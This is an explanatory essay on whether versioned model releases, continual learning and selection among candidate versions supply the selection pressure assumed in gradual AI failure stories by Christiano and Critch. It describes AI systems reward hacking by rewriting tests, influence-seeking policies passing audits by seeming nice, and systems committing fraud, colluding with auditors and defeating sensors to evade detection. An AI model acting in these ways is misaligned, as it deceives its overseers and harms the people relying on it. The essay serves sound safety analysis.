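# Do versioned releases and continual learning create the selection pressure in gradual AI failure stories?

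## How language models are trained, tested and released

Gradual AI failure is the idea that AI systems could do lasting harm little by little, as economic and technical processes come to favour systems that look successful over systems that do what people want. The best-known accounts, written between 2019 and 2021, require a process that rewards AI systems for their results in the world. Whether such a process exists today depends on how developers train language models, how they choose which ones to release, and how the models can still change after release.

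Selection pressure is the tendency of a process to keep or strengthen whatever scores well on the measure it uses. Suppose a company builds several chatbots and each month keeps the one whose users send the most messages. A chatbot that ends every answer with a teaser will do well, so after a year the surviving chatbot probably uses teasers, although nobody asked for them and perhaps nobody noticed them. This trait has appeared in practice. In March 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated one of its models to cut phrases such as "You'll never believe…", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Whatever caused the habit, people at the company disliked it and tried to reduce it.

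### Training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A version, or checkpoint, is one fixed set of weights that a developer can test, release, store and restore. If a developer saves the weights on Monday, trains further and saves again on Friday, it has two versions and can go back to Monday's if it is not satisfied with Friday's.

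Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates how to change each weight to make the true continuation more likely, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Each of these changes is called a gradient update, and pretraining consists of an enormous number of them. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may not respond to a question with an answer. The consequences of using earlier models affect pretraining only through documents that those models wrote or that people wrote about them.

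Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which gradient updates bring the model's responses closer to a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

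Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process scores each one, and gradient updates make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI combines several, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it agrees with the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

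The mixture matters as much as the ingredients. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each a is the importance that the developer gives it. Take an invented case with two signals, correctness and popularity, and two answers to a user who wants an opinion on a business plan. The candid answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for popularity, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80 per cent of the total, the candid answer earns 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours candour. If the two signals count equally, the candid answer earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. Neither the prompt nor either signal has changed, and training now favours flattery.

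Both signals in this example are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what is wanted. A proxy can stop matching what is wanted when a process optimizes it hard. The thumbs-up button in a chat product is a proxy for usefulness. People usually press it because an answer helped them, but some press it because a wrong answer was pleasant to read. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests so that any program passes, earning full reward for a program that does not work.

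Data from real users can enter this pipeline at several points, with different effects on the model. A developer could add past conversations to the text for pretraining or the examples for fine-tuning, and the model would learn to imitate them. It could also use prompts from real users in reinforcement learning, which changes what the model practises on but not how success is judged. When a developer turns users' ratings into a reward signal, the model moves towards whatever earned good ratings, regardless of why people gave them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a short commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of the ratings, since the company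 had been collecting them for a couple of years. A feedback button in a product therefore doesn't show that the developer trains the model on the ratings.

### Release review

Developers review a finished candidate before releasing it to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in May 2024 and released five major updates to it in the following year. OpenAI says each update involved new post-training, and its staff often tested many small adjustments to the training process separately before combining them into one model. The combined model then went through four kinds of review.

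Offline evaluations run the candidate on prepared sets of questions, with no users present. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company described them as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users. Experienced staff also talked to the candidate in spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests missed. These checks relied openly on judgement and taste.

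Safety evaluations could block a launch, but mostly over the direct harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, it checked whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses, known as red teaming. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to stop a particular launch. After the April 2025 failure, it committed to treating hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch.

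Only the small A/B test put the candidate in front of ordinary users. An A/B test gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of people and compares the results. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. This is a second way for deployment outcomes to shape what the public gets, and it works without gradient updates. Training has already produced the candidates, and the results help decide which one the public gets. Later sections call this selection among versions. In April 2025, OpenAI gave favourable A/B results more weight than the concerns of testers who felt that something was slightly off.

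Developers have since added other tests. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had external evaluators test a new model before release, including METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes an automated behavioural audit, which tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, and an extension of the company's alignment testing to scenarios modelled on real incidents. Through that extension, real incidents can indirectly affect later models. An accident with one version becomes a test for its successors, and a candidate that repeats the mistake does worse in review. This selects against harm, as long as somebody noticed the accident and understood it well enough to write the test.

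### What can change after release

In a versioned release, training ends before launch, and everyone uses the same weights until a new version replaces them. Anthropic promises programmers who build on its models, in *Model IDs and versioning*, that each model ID (the name a program uses to request a model) refers to one fixed set of weights and that any update gets a new ID. Conversations with such a model don't change its weights.

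Product names do not correspond one-to-one with models. The name GPT-4o covered successive versions, so someone who used it in June 2024 and again in April 2025 was using different weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved for work in those fields.

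Developers can change how an AI system behaves without changing any model's weights. The simplest way is to edit the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Developers can also change the routing, which determines which model receives a message. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that it judged better at handling them. Anthropic says it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic for choosing among possible next words without changing a model's ID, occasionally with small visible effects.

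Some of these changes respond directly to how people behave. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It made a further small cut in February based on testing. A deployment outcome therefore changed the product within a single version, through a setting that staff could restore in a day. The January change also lowered a third setting by accident, which staff later restored.

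Stored memory comes closest to learning. It consists of notes about a user that the system saves and reads again in later conversations. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has kept these notes as separate entries since July 2026, reading and updating them during conversations, and users have been able to edit or delete any of them since August. If continual learning means learning that continues after deployment and lasts beyond a single conversation, memory is a modest form of it. Memory changes the text the model receives when it answers one user, and that user can read and delete the notes, which nobody can do with a gradient update.

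### From outcome to changed weights

The ways developers train and release models, or propose to, differ mainly in how long a deployment outcome takes to change a model's weights. A deployment outcome is anything that happens because a released model acted.

| Arrangement | Delay from outcome to changed weights | What drives the change |
|---|---|---|
| No use of outcomes | Outcomes never reach the weights | Texts, examples and ratings that the developer prepares |
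| Periodic retraining | Weeks to months | Records of use, which join the training of the next version |
| Updates every few hours | Hours | Fresh outcomes, which update one shared model |
| Learning within each deployed copy | Potentially minutes or less | The experience of each copy, which updates that copy alone |

The first two rows cover most of the industry. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers other than Cursor train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new named model every few months. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 belongs in the second row because OpenAI used ratings from the product to train a new version. The two rows can be hard to tell apart from outside. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and relevance, which could mean that OpenAI trained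 it with a reward signal computed from ratings, or that staff read complaints and then wrote better examples.

Jackson and his co-authors work at Cursor, whose code editor suggests a programmer's next edit, and their system is in the third row. It relies on online updates, which are changes to the weights that a developer computes from recent live use and sends back into service. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to put a checkpoint into service and collect the data for the next training step, which are records of which suggestions programmers accepted. At that pace a model could go through more than 4,000 such cycles in a year, compared with GPT-4o's five major updates. The number of updates is a poor measure of total selection pressure, because one periodic retraining can include many gradient updates in a single release. But frequent updates limit review, because expert testers can't spend several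 days on a model that will be out of date within hours.

In the fourth arrangement, each copy would adjust its own weights as it worked, so initially identical copies would come to differ depending on their tasks and users. All four kinds of review examine the version, which would then be only each copy's starting point.

The table has no row for choosing among finished versions. A developer that never trains on outcomes may still run A/B tests and release the version that performs best. The outcomes then determine which weights people use without changing the weights themselves.

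### One developer's releases in 2026

Anthropic now releases new model versions in quick succession. It records eleven launch dates for Claude models between 5 February and 7 October 2026, and it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on a twelfth, 9 November.

| Model line | Launch dates in 2026, with version number |
|---|---|
| Opus | 5 February (4.6), 16 April (4.7), 28 May (4.8), 24 July (5), 22 September (5.5) |
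| Sonnet | 17 February (4.6), 30 June (5), 28 September (5.5) |
| Fable and Mythos | 9 June (5), 1 September (5.1), 9 November (5.2) |
| Haiku | 7 October (5.5) |

The launches are about 25 days apart on average, but the gaps within a single model line are longer. Opus had a new version roughly every eight weeks, so the weights change about six times a year for a customer who always uses the newest Opus. Haiku, the small and cheap model, had gone almost a year without a new version.

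Old versions stay in service for a time after new ones are released. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists sixteen model IDs in full service at the start of December 2026, the oldest dating from October 2025. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and has committed to preserving the weights for the long term. It can also take a model out of service much faster. On 12 June it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching Fable 5, and it began to restore access on 1 July.

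New pretraining runs start less often. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 to give it time to improve its safeguards, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, citing CNN, added that Anthropic wants a 14-day waiting period before it uses newly trained models to create later ones. An existing model can influence its successor without any user involvement by helping to make it, for instance by writing the ideal responses on which the successor trains, and the waiting period would slow this process.

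## What the failure stories of 2019–2021 say about selection

The gradual failure stories discussed here come from three texts written between 2019 and 2021. Depending on the story, selection occurs among the strategies people try, in training, in competition between companies, or through the penalties AI systems receive for bad results. Releasing fixed versions prevents some of these kinds of selection and barely affects others.

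### Proxies and trial and error

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, wrote the LessWrong essay *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the popular picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and seizes power.

Part I of *What failure looks like* begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone could try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for actions that will win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Neither will help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, which requires understanding what would be good for him and why. Similarly, Christiano says it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live well.

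People already do better at goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can try so many more strategies. In his story, companies, police forces and legislatures adopt proxies and pursue them very effectively. A police force that aims for fewer complaints and a stronger feeling of safety ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. At first people notice such problems, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. As the world becomes more complicated, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them to trial and error, which also begins to optimize for easily measured targets.

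Selection in Part I acts on strategies, with the measure as the proxy. A round lasts as long as it takes to try a strategy and read the result, which might be an afternoon for an advertisement and several years for a law. A model's weights don't have to change in any of these rounds. Suppose a shop asks a fixed language model for a thousand advertisements, runs them all and keeps the twenty that sell the most. If misleading advertisements sell best, most of the twenty will be misleading. Next month the shop can paste them into its prompt and ask the same model for a thousand more in the same style.

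### Influence-seeking policies

Part II concerns policies, the rules that determine what a system does in each situation. Some patterns try to expand their influence, and Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to take over the systems they belong to unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. He worries that machine learning will produce them too. Training searches through a vast number of policies and keeps the ones that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world, an influence-seeking policy would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

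This selection happens at every gradient update during training and is based on the training objective. That objective could consist entirely of prepared problems with known answers, so it doesn't have to depend on deployment outcomes. A developer that ends training before launch and ignores what its users do could still release an influence-seeking model.

The argument holds even if influence-seeking policies score no higher than the ones developers intended. If the two score equally, training doesn't select against influence-seekers, and how often they appear depends on how training searches the possible policies. Christiano says he doesn't know how often that would be. Many goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is very specific, which suggests that influence-seekers are common. On the other hand, training changes a policy gradually, so a model might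 already be doing roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. Christiano answers that a sophisticated model with an imperfect grasp of its goal could improve its score equally well by understanding the goal a little better or by seeking influence a little more.

He thought influence-seeking was very plausible by default, and that it was possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. These are one researcher's judgements from 2019, and he offered no experiments to support them.

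After release, a second kind of selection begins, because people choose which systems to trust. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Audits before a launch carry the same risk, because they remove the influence-seekers they can detect and pass the ones that behave well under audit. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system and argues that they work only while the suppressor knows more than the system it suppresses. If AI systems outthink people, the suppressors must be AI systems too, and they face the same selection pressure.

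Meanwhile the influence-seekers make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving good advice so that people will consult them more widely. Small failures occur, such as an automated company that steals money, and people may fix them so promptly that they never see a medium-sized failure that would alert them to the danger. Eventually the world depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seekers then have no more reason to cooperate, and a war or a cyberattack could set off the collapse.

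Christiano writes that his concern "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training". It applies whether trial and error consists of gradient updates or of engineers adjusting an automated company by hand. It therefore covers much of what developers of today's language models do between versions, since an engineer who edits a system prompt, watches the usage figures and keeps the edit has completed one round of trial and error.

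The remark broadens the argument, but it doesn't make every route equally dangerous. An engineer goes through far fewer rounds than a training run and usually knows what changed. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks that avoiding end-to-end optimization, in which a single training process shapes a whole system according to its final results, may help prevent influence-seeking from emerging, because people better understand the reasoning involved. Once influence-seekers exist, though, he expects a messy economy of many interacting systems to give them more opportunities.

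### Companies that keep their early objectives

Two years later, selection among companies moved to the centre of the discussion. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

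The main story is the Production Web. Technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, property, construction and manufacturing, until they can operate without any company outside their web. Within a few years, most of them replace all their human workers with software and robots, and give the workers generous severance pay. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, nobody can stop the companies. They then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

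Selection occurs at two points in the Production Web story. Early on, developers tune the management software to yield productive business practices. This tuning produces the companies' true objectives, which are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters. Competition then acts on the companies, which gain or lose business according to how quickly and cheaply they produce. The early objectives persist because the companies that have them outcompete the others. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a related nested structure, in which markets act as an outer check on the optimization inside a firm. In the Production Web, this outer check works as intended, but the problem is that it rewards production.

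The objectives may not stay exactly as the early tuning left them. One company in the web develops engineering software that can upgrade the management software. Critch doesn't specify what the upgrades optimize, and the story doesn't depend on it. If they optimize sales, outcomes keep reshaping the systems. If they only make the software faster, the systems become more capable but keep their original objectives.

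Critch retells the story with different details to show how little they matter. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the web, and countries with loose regulations boom while stricter countries relax their rules or decline. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world on course towards faster production. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not avert the outcome, because another company would take over its role. He therefore thinks people may also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

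A faster version shows how traits could spread between systems without anyone training one system on another's results. A company releases free bargaining software for building decentralized autonomous organizations, automated businesses that run on digital contracts. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Some set up anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with these organizations. Between days 120 and 180, others notice that this works and do the same, so copying a rival serves the same role as a gradient update in training.

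Not all of Critch's stories involve selection. In his Flash War, two countries threaten each other with automatic retaliation, and a malfunctioning detector starts a war that kills everyone.

### Penalties for discovered fraud

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written a few months earlier. The story concerns outer alignment, the problem of choosing an objective that would give people what they want if a system pursued it faithfully. Inner alignment, getting training to produce a system that pursues the objective, turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in the story. Christiano made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

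Machine learning systems run factories, invest money and design weapons, and people can no longer judge their plans. Investors can't assess an argument that depends on what an alien-looking economy will do in six months. People therefore judge by results, such as whether the balance in their account goes up, whether consumers like the products and whether cities survive in war games.

The systems exploit the way they are rewarded. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting communications so that everything looks fine. People respond by changing the rewards. They impose a large negative reward when they discover a fraud, and when an audit turns out to be wrong, they use the corrected figures and add a penalty.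 The systems learn to treat early results as a clue to a longer-term goal, which includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year.

An invented calculation shows why this works well without working completely. An adviser can earn its client an honest 6 points, or 9 points through a fraud that costs it 100 points if anyone finds out. With a discovery probability of p, the expected reward for the fraud is

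9 − 100p.

If auditors would catch the fraud one time in ten, its expected reward is −1 and training favours honesty. If they would catch it only one time in a hundred, its expected reward rises to 8 and training favours the fraud. A larger penalty or a better auditor removes more kinds of fraud, but those that remain are harder to find.

In the story, people keep making misbehavior more likely to be discovered. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that corrupting any one part of the system achieves nothing. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules make each attack traceable, so that the harm counts in the reward function of every AI system in the world. This works for years, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have. But machines eventually build and maintain the sensors, and people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Finally,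 the AI systems defeat all the sensors at once and replace their own training data with images of perfect news.

In this story, selection happens as AI systems across the whole economy are trained on a measure that people keep revising. Each new kind of fraud or harm starts another round. Christiano imagined about three years passing between a world that looks slightly strange and the end of the story. He thought a much slower pace would make it significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems.

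### The conditions for selection

Deployment results need four things to select anything. The first is variation, because a process can only keep a trait that some candidate already has. A company that compares five chatbots, none of which flatters, won't get a flatterer by choosing the most popular one. Training produces its own variation, because a model can give many different responses to the same prompt.

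There must also be a measure that depends, even if only loosely, on outcomes in the world. A thumbs-up, a sale and a lawsuit are all outcomes, although each captures only part of what the model did.

Inheritance means that whatever scored well carries over into later systems, through weights, training data or the habits of the company that runs them. It can fail even when a measure works perfectly. For example, Claude's stored memory may contain a lesson from one user's conversations, but the lesson reaches only that user.

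Finally, there must be enough rounds of selection. A single comparison only picks the best available option, so a trait that builds up through small improvements needs many comparisons, and more if the measure is noisy.

Selection under these conditions doesn't have to be harmful. The stories also assume that the measure diverges from what people want and that people fail to correct it in time.

| Story | What varies | Measure | What carries over | Rounds | Does it need training on outcomes after release? |
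|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I: proxies | Strategies that people and AI systems try | Profit, complaints, reported satisfaction | Strategies that institutions keep using | One per trial, over days or years | No, though it would speed things up |
| Part II: influence-seeking | Policies that training comes across | The training objective, and later people's trust | Weights, and later wider responsibility | Every gradient update, then every decision about whom to trust | No |
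| Production Web | Companies and their degree of automation | Speed and cost of production | Early objectives, plus methods that rivals copy | Continuous competition | No, once the early tuning is over |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Actions of AI systems across the economy | Reported results, with later penalties | What the systems learn from rewards and penalties | One for each newly discovered problem | Yes |

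Only the 2021 story needs AI systems to keep learning from their results. The adviser stops buying into Ponzi schemes because an earlier discovery changed its reward, and the defence against drones works because the penalties reach every system. If training ended for good before release, the systems would keep the crude faults people found in the first few months and wouldn't gradually learn to avoid detection. Even retraining every two months on corrected audits would teach them to avoid it, as long as the new versions arrived before the world had changed too much for the old lessons to apply.

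Christiano thought the story could still happen if the technology changed a lot, or even if systems did almost no learning. A system with fixed weights might plan by searching for actions that lead to good reports, and people could revise the definition of a good report each time it cheated. Its planning would then lead to the same trouble. A ban on training from outcomes would therefore prevent the failure as he describes it, but might not prevent every version.

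The other stories depend much less on how developers update their models. In Part I and the Production Web, institutions can do the selecting even if the models' weights never change. Part II needs only ordinary training before release and people who then hand over responsibility to whatever performs well. Continual learning could still make all of them worse by adding more rounds of selection.

### The critique of Part I

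On 27 December 2019 the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky posted *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which questions whether Part I is likely enough to worry about. It raises three objections, none of which its author considered decisive.

Grue_Slinky thinks that people usually try a new technology on everything and soon notice where it fails. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. More broadly, computers made it far easier to optimize whatever people could put into numbers, but people didn't stop caring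 about love or justice.

The most convincing reply is that Dantzig's algorithm only made recommendations, so he could read the menu and refuse the vinegar. The systems in Part I act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes, so the damage may begin before anyone checks their decisions. Another commenter thought Part I applied only when AI ran a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, for which history has no real precedent. That condition weakens the comparison with Dantzig, but it also makes the story hard to test before it is far advanced.

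Grue_Slinky's second objection is that the failure in Part I should appear gradually, well before AI matches human abilities, yet there was no particular sign of it by the end of the 2010s despite widespread use of machine learning. One commenter replied by pointing to biased classifiers, since nobody can measure fairness properly. Another quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that social media algorithms rewarded for clicks make their users more extreme and therefore more predictable. This would be a striking example of selection on outcomes, but in the same quotation, the person reporting Russell's remarks described arguing with him about the feedback loop. That person added that Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, said the company had changed its system some time before. Neither reply included measurements showing that optimization had pushed a proxy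 away from its purpose in the way Part I describes.

Better evidence is now available, though it supports both sides. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o relied partly on users' ratings and produced a flattering model, so the proxy did diverge from what the developer wanted. OpenAI then withdrew the update, as Grue_Slinky would have expected. Part I predicts that withdrawals will become harder as systems grow more complex, and one quick correction in a chat product isn't enough to test that prediction.

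The last objection is that Christiano has no special reason to single out ease of measurement. Machine learning also favours tasks with huge amounts of data, and anybody could write a worrying story about that imbalance instead. A country's output, for instance, is easy to measure, but history offers at most a few hundred data points. One commenter found the shortage of data the most persuasive of the limitations, and expected deep learning to overcome the others in time. The same commenter thought self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels, would make the shortage less important. Language models have since borne out part of that reply, since pretraining on raw text lets them attempt many tasks with few examples, though it doesn't add more years of economic history.

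Grue_Slinky's challenge leaves open why people who noticed the problem wouldn't simply fix it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five mechanisms that could lock in the use of bad proxies:

- Organisations that refuse to use the systems fall behind those that do.
- People who profit from the systems influence the regulators.
- It may be unclear for a long time whether the results are bad, since many measures of welfare are rising.
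- Society may come to depend on the systems.
- The systems themselves may resist change.

Clarke's example of the first mechanism is predictive policing. A police chief might realise that an algorithm is unfair and keep it anyway, because dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and harm the chief's career. Competition favours chiefs who keep the algorithm, and the algorithm needn't learn anything. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, doubted the example. He wasn't sure that somebody with full control and a long view would prefer higher crime, higher costs and only human bias to keeping the algorithm. Shah also thought dependency and resistance were stronger reasons to expect lock-in than the other three mechanisms.

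Clarke also found precedents outside computing. Māori chiefs in New Zealand each needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made them better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Shah considered the analogy surprisingly good. It shows how a society can lose control through a series of choices that each make sense at the time. But the British already had their own aims when they arrived, whereas Part I has to explain where the AI systems' aims come from.

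In December 2021 Christiano gave his own account of the difficulty on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. People may have nobody else to delegate to who gets things done as efficiently. They may also discover the problem only after the AI systems are powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that somehow nothing happens, and never learns whom to hold responsible. This was his default picture because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought the result would look more like violent conflict.

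## How developers choose among candidate versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a company typically ends up with several variants of a model that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks, because their post-training or settings differed. The company then has to choose one as the official model. This choice is selection among versions, and it can meet all four conditions for selection even if no gradient update is based on it.

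### From many training runs to one release

A developer might create several candidates by running post-training repeatedly from the same base model, changing the examples, the importance of each reward signal or the length of reinforcement learning. Even runs with identical settings can produce different models, because training includes random choices such as the order of the examples. The developer then tests and ranks the candidates and releases one. The next round starts from either the released model's weights or its recipe, meaning the data and settings used to train it.

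When developers train the next version from the winner's weights, it inherits everything the winner learned, including accidental quirks. If they reuse only the training recipe, the next version inherits just the traits that the recipe tends to produce again, so a quirk that came from a random ordering of examples will probably disappear.

Suppose a developer trains eight candidates with a reward signal that checks only the final answers to mathematics problems. The signal ignores expressions of doubt, so the candidates differ by chance in how often they express it. Doubt appears in 10 per cent of one candidate's replies and 2 per cent of another's. In an A/B test, users give the more confident candidate better ratings, so the developer releases it and trains the next eight candidates from its weights. Doubt appears in 1 to 3 per cent of their replies, and users again prefer the most confident.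 After a few releases the model almost never expresses doubt, although no reward signal measured doubt and no gradient update used a rating.

Developers also make choices long before they have a finished candidate. OpenAI tests small adjustments separately, and each test is a round of selection, so there are more rounds than releases. Adjustments that look good separately can still do harm together, and OpenAI suspected that this had happened in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

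The choice is less mechanical than in the invented example because staff usually have to weigh many tests. This makes it harder for a trait to be selected just because it improves one score. But the candidates are often so close that one strong result can decide the choice, and Singh and colleagues think a clear lead on a popular leaderboard can have that effect.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

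The leaderboard in the study is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. On this kind of scale, a model should win about 64 per cent of its contests against one scored 100 points lower.

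Singh and colleagues audited 243 models from 42 providers, using records of about two million contests. They found that some companies could test several unreleased models under false names and publish only the best score. They traced 27 such models tested from January to March 2025 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

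Testing many variants and publishing the best inflates the score even if every variant is equally good. Each measured score includes some luck, because a finite number of people voted. If a company tests N variants with measured scores β̂₁ to β̂ₙ, the highest one is expected to be above the average:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ], whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary.

It is less certain how much developers gain by testing several variants and choosing the best. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same family, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score.

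They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

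LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that difference arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a win rate of just under 52 per cent against an equal rival, and it said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It attributed the 17-point gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise. It also said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024.

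The operator is right about the identical copies, whose margins of error overlap heavily. But choosing between them isn't the kind of selection that matters in the failure stories, because the public gets the same weights whichever copy wins. The experiment with two different variants is more relevant. Their margins overlap only slightly, so voters probably preferred one, and a company that released it would be giving the public a model that suited the voters' taste.

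LMArena doesn't deny this and considers it desirable. It says a good benchmark should help companies find their best models, and The Decoder quotes the operator as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the published ranking is fair. For selection, it matters more whether voters' preferences match what is good for people. New votes can't show this, because they only measure the same preferences more precisely.

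The Llama 4 episode shows that a candidate can win votes without being released. The leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the version that Meta had released for download, so voters could judge it too. The customized version influenced Meta's reputation, but the people who downloaded Llama 4 got different weights.

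Arena still lets companies test several unreleased variants anonymously and gives them the results privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026. When a company releases one of them, Arena marks the variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck in the published score but don't change which variant the company picked.

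Arena also shares conversations with the companies to help them improve their models, so the test can affect weights directly. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling those on the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. Even so, the experiment suggests that training can adapt a model to one audience's prompts without making it much better in general.

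### Incentives that ordinary training hides

Developers choosing among versions can also reward the effects of behaviour over a longer period than training does. In reinforcement learning, a response normally gets a score soon after the model writes it. An A/B test might compare how often people return over a month, so a version could do well because it changed its users in the first week.

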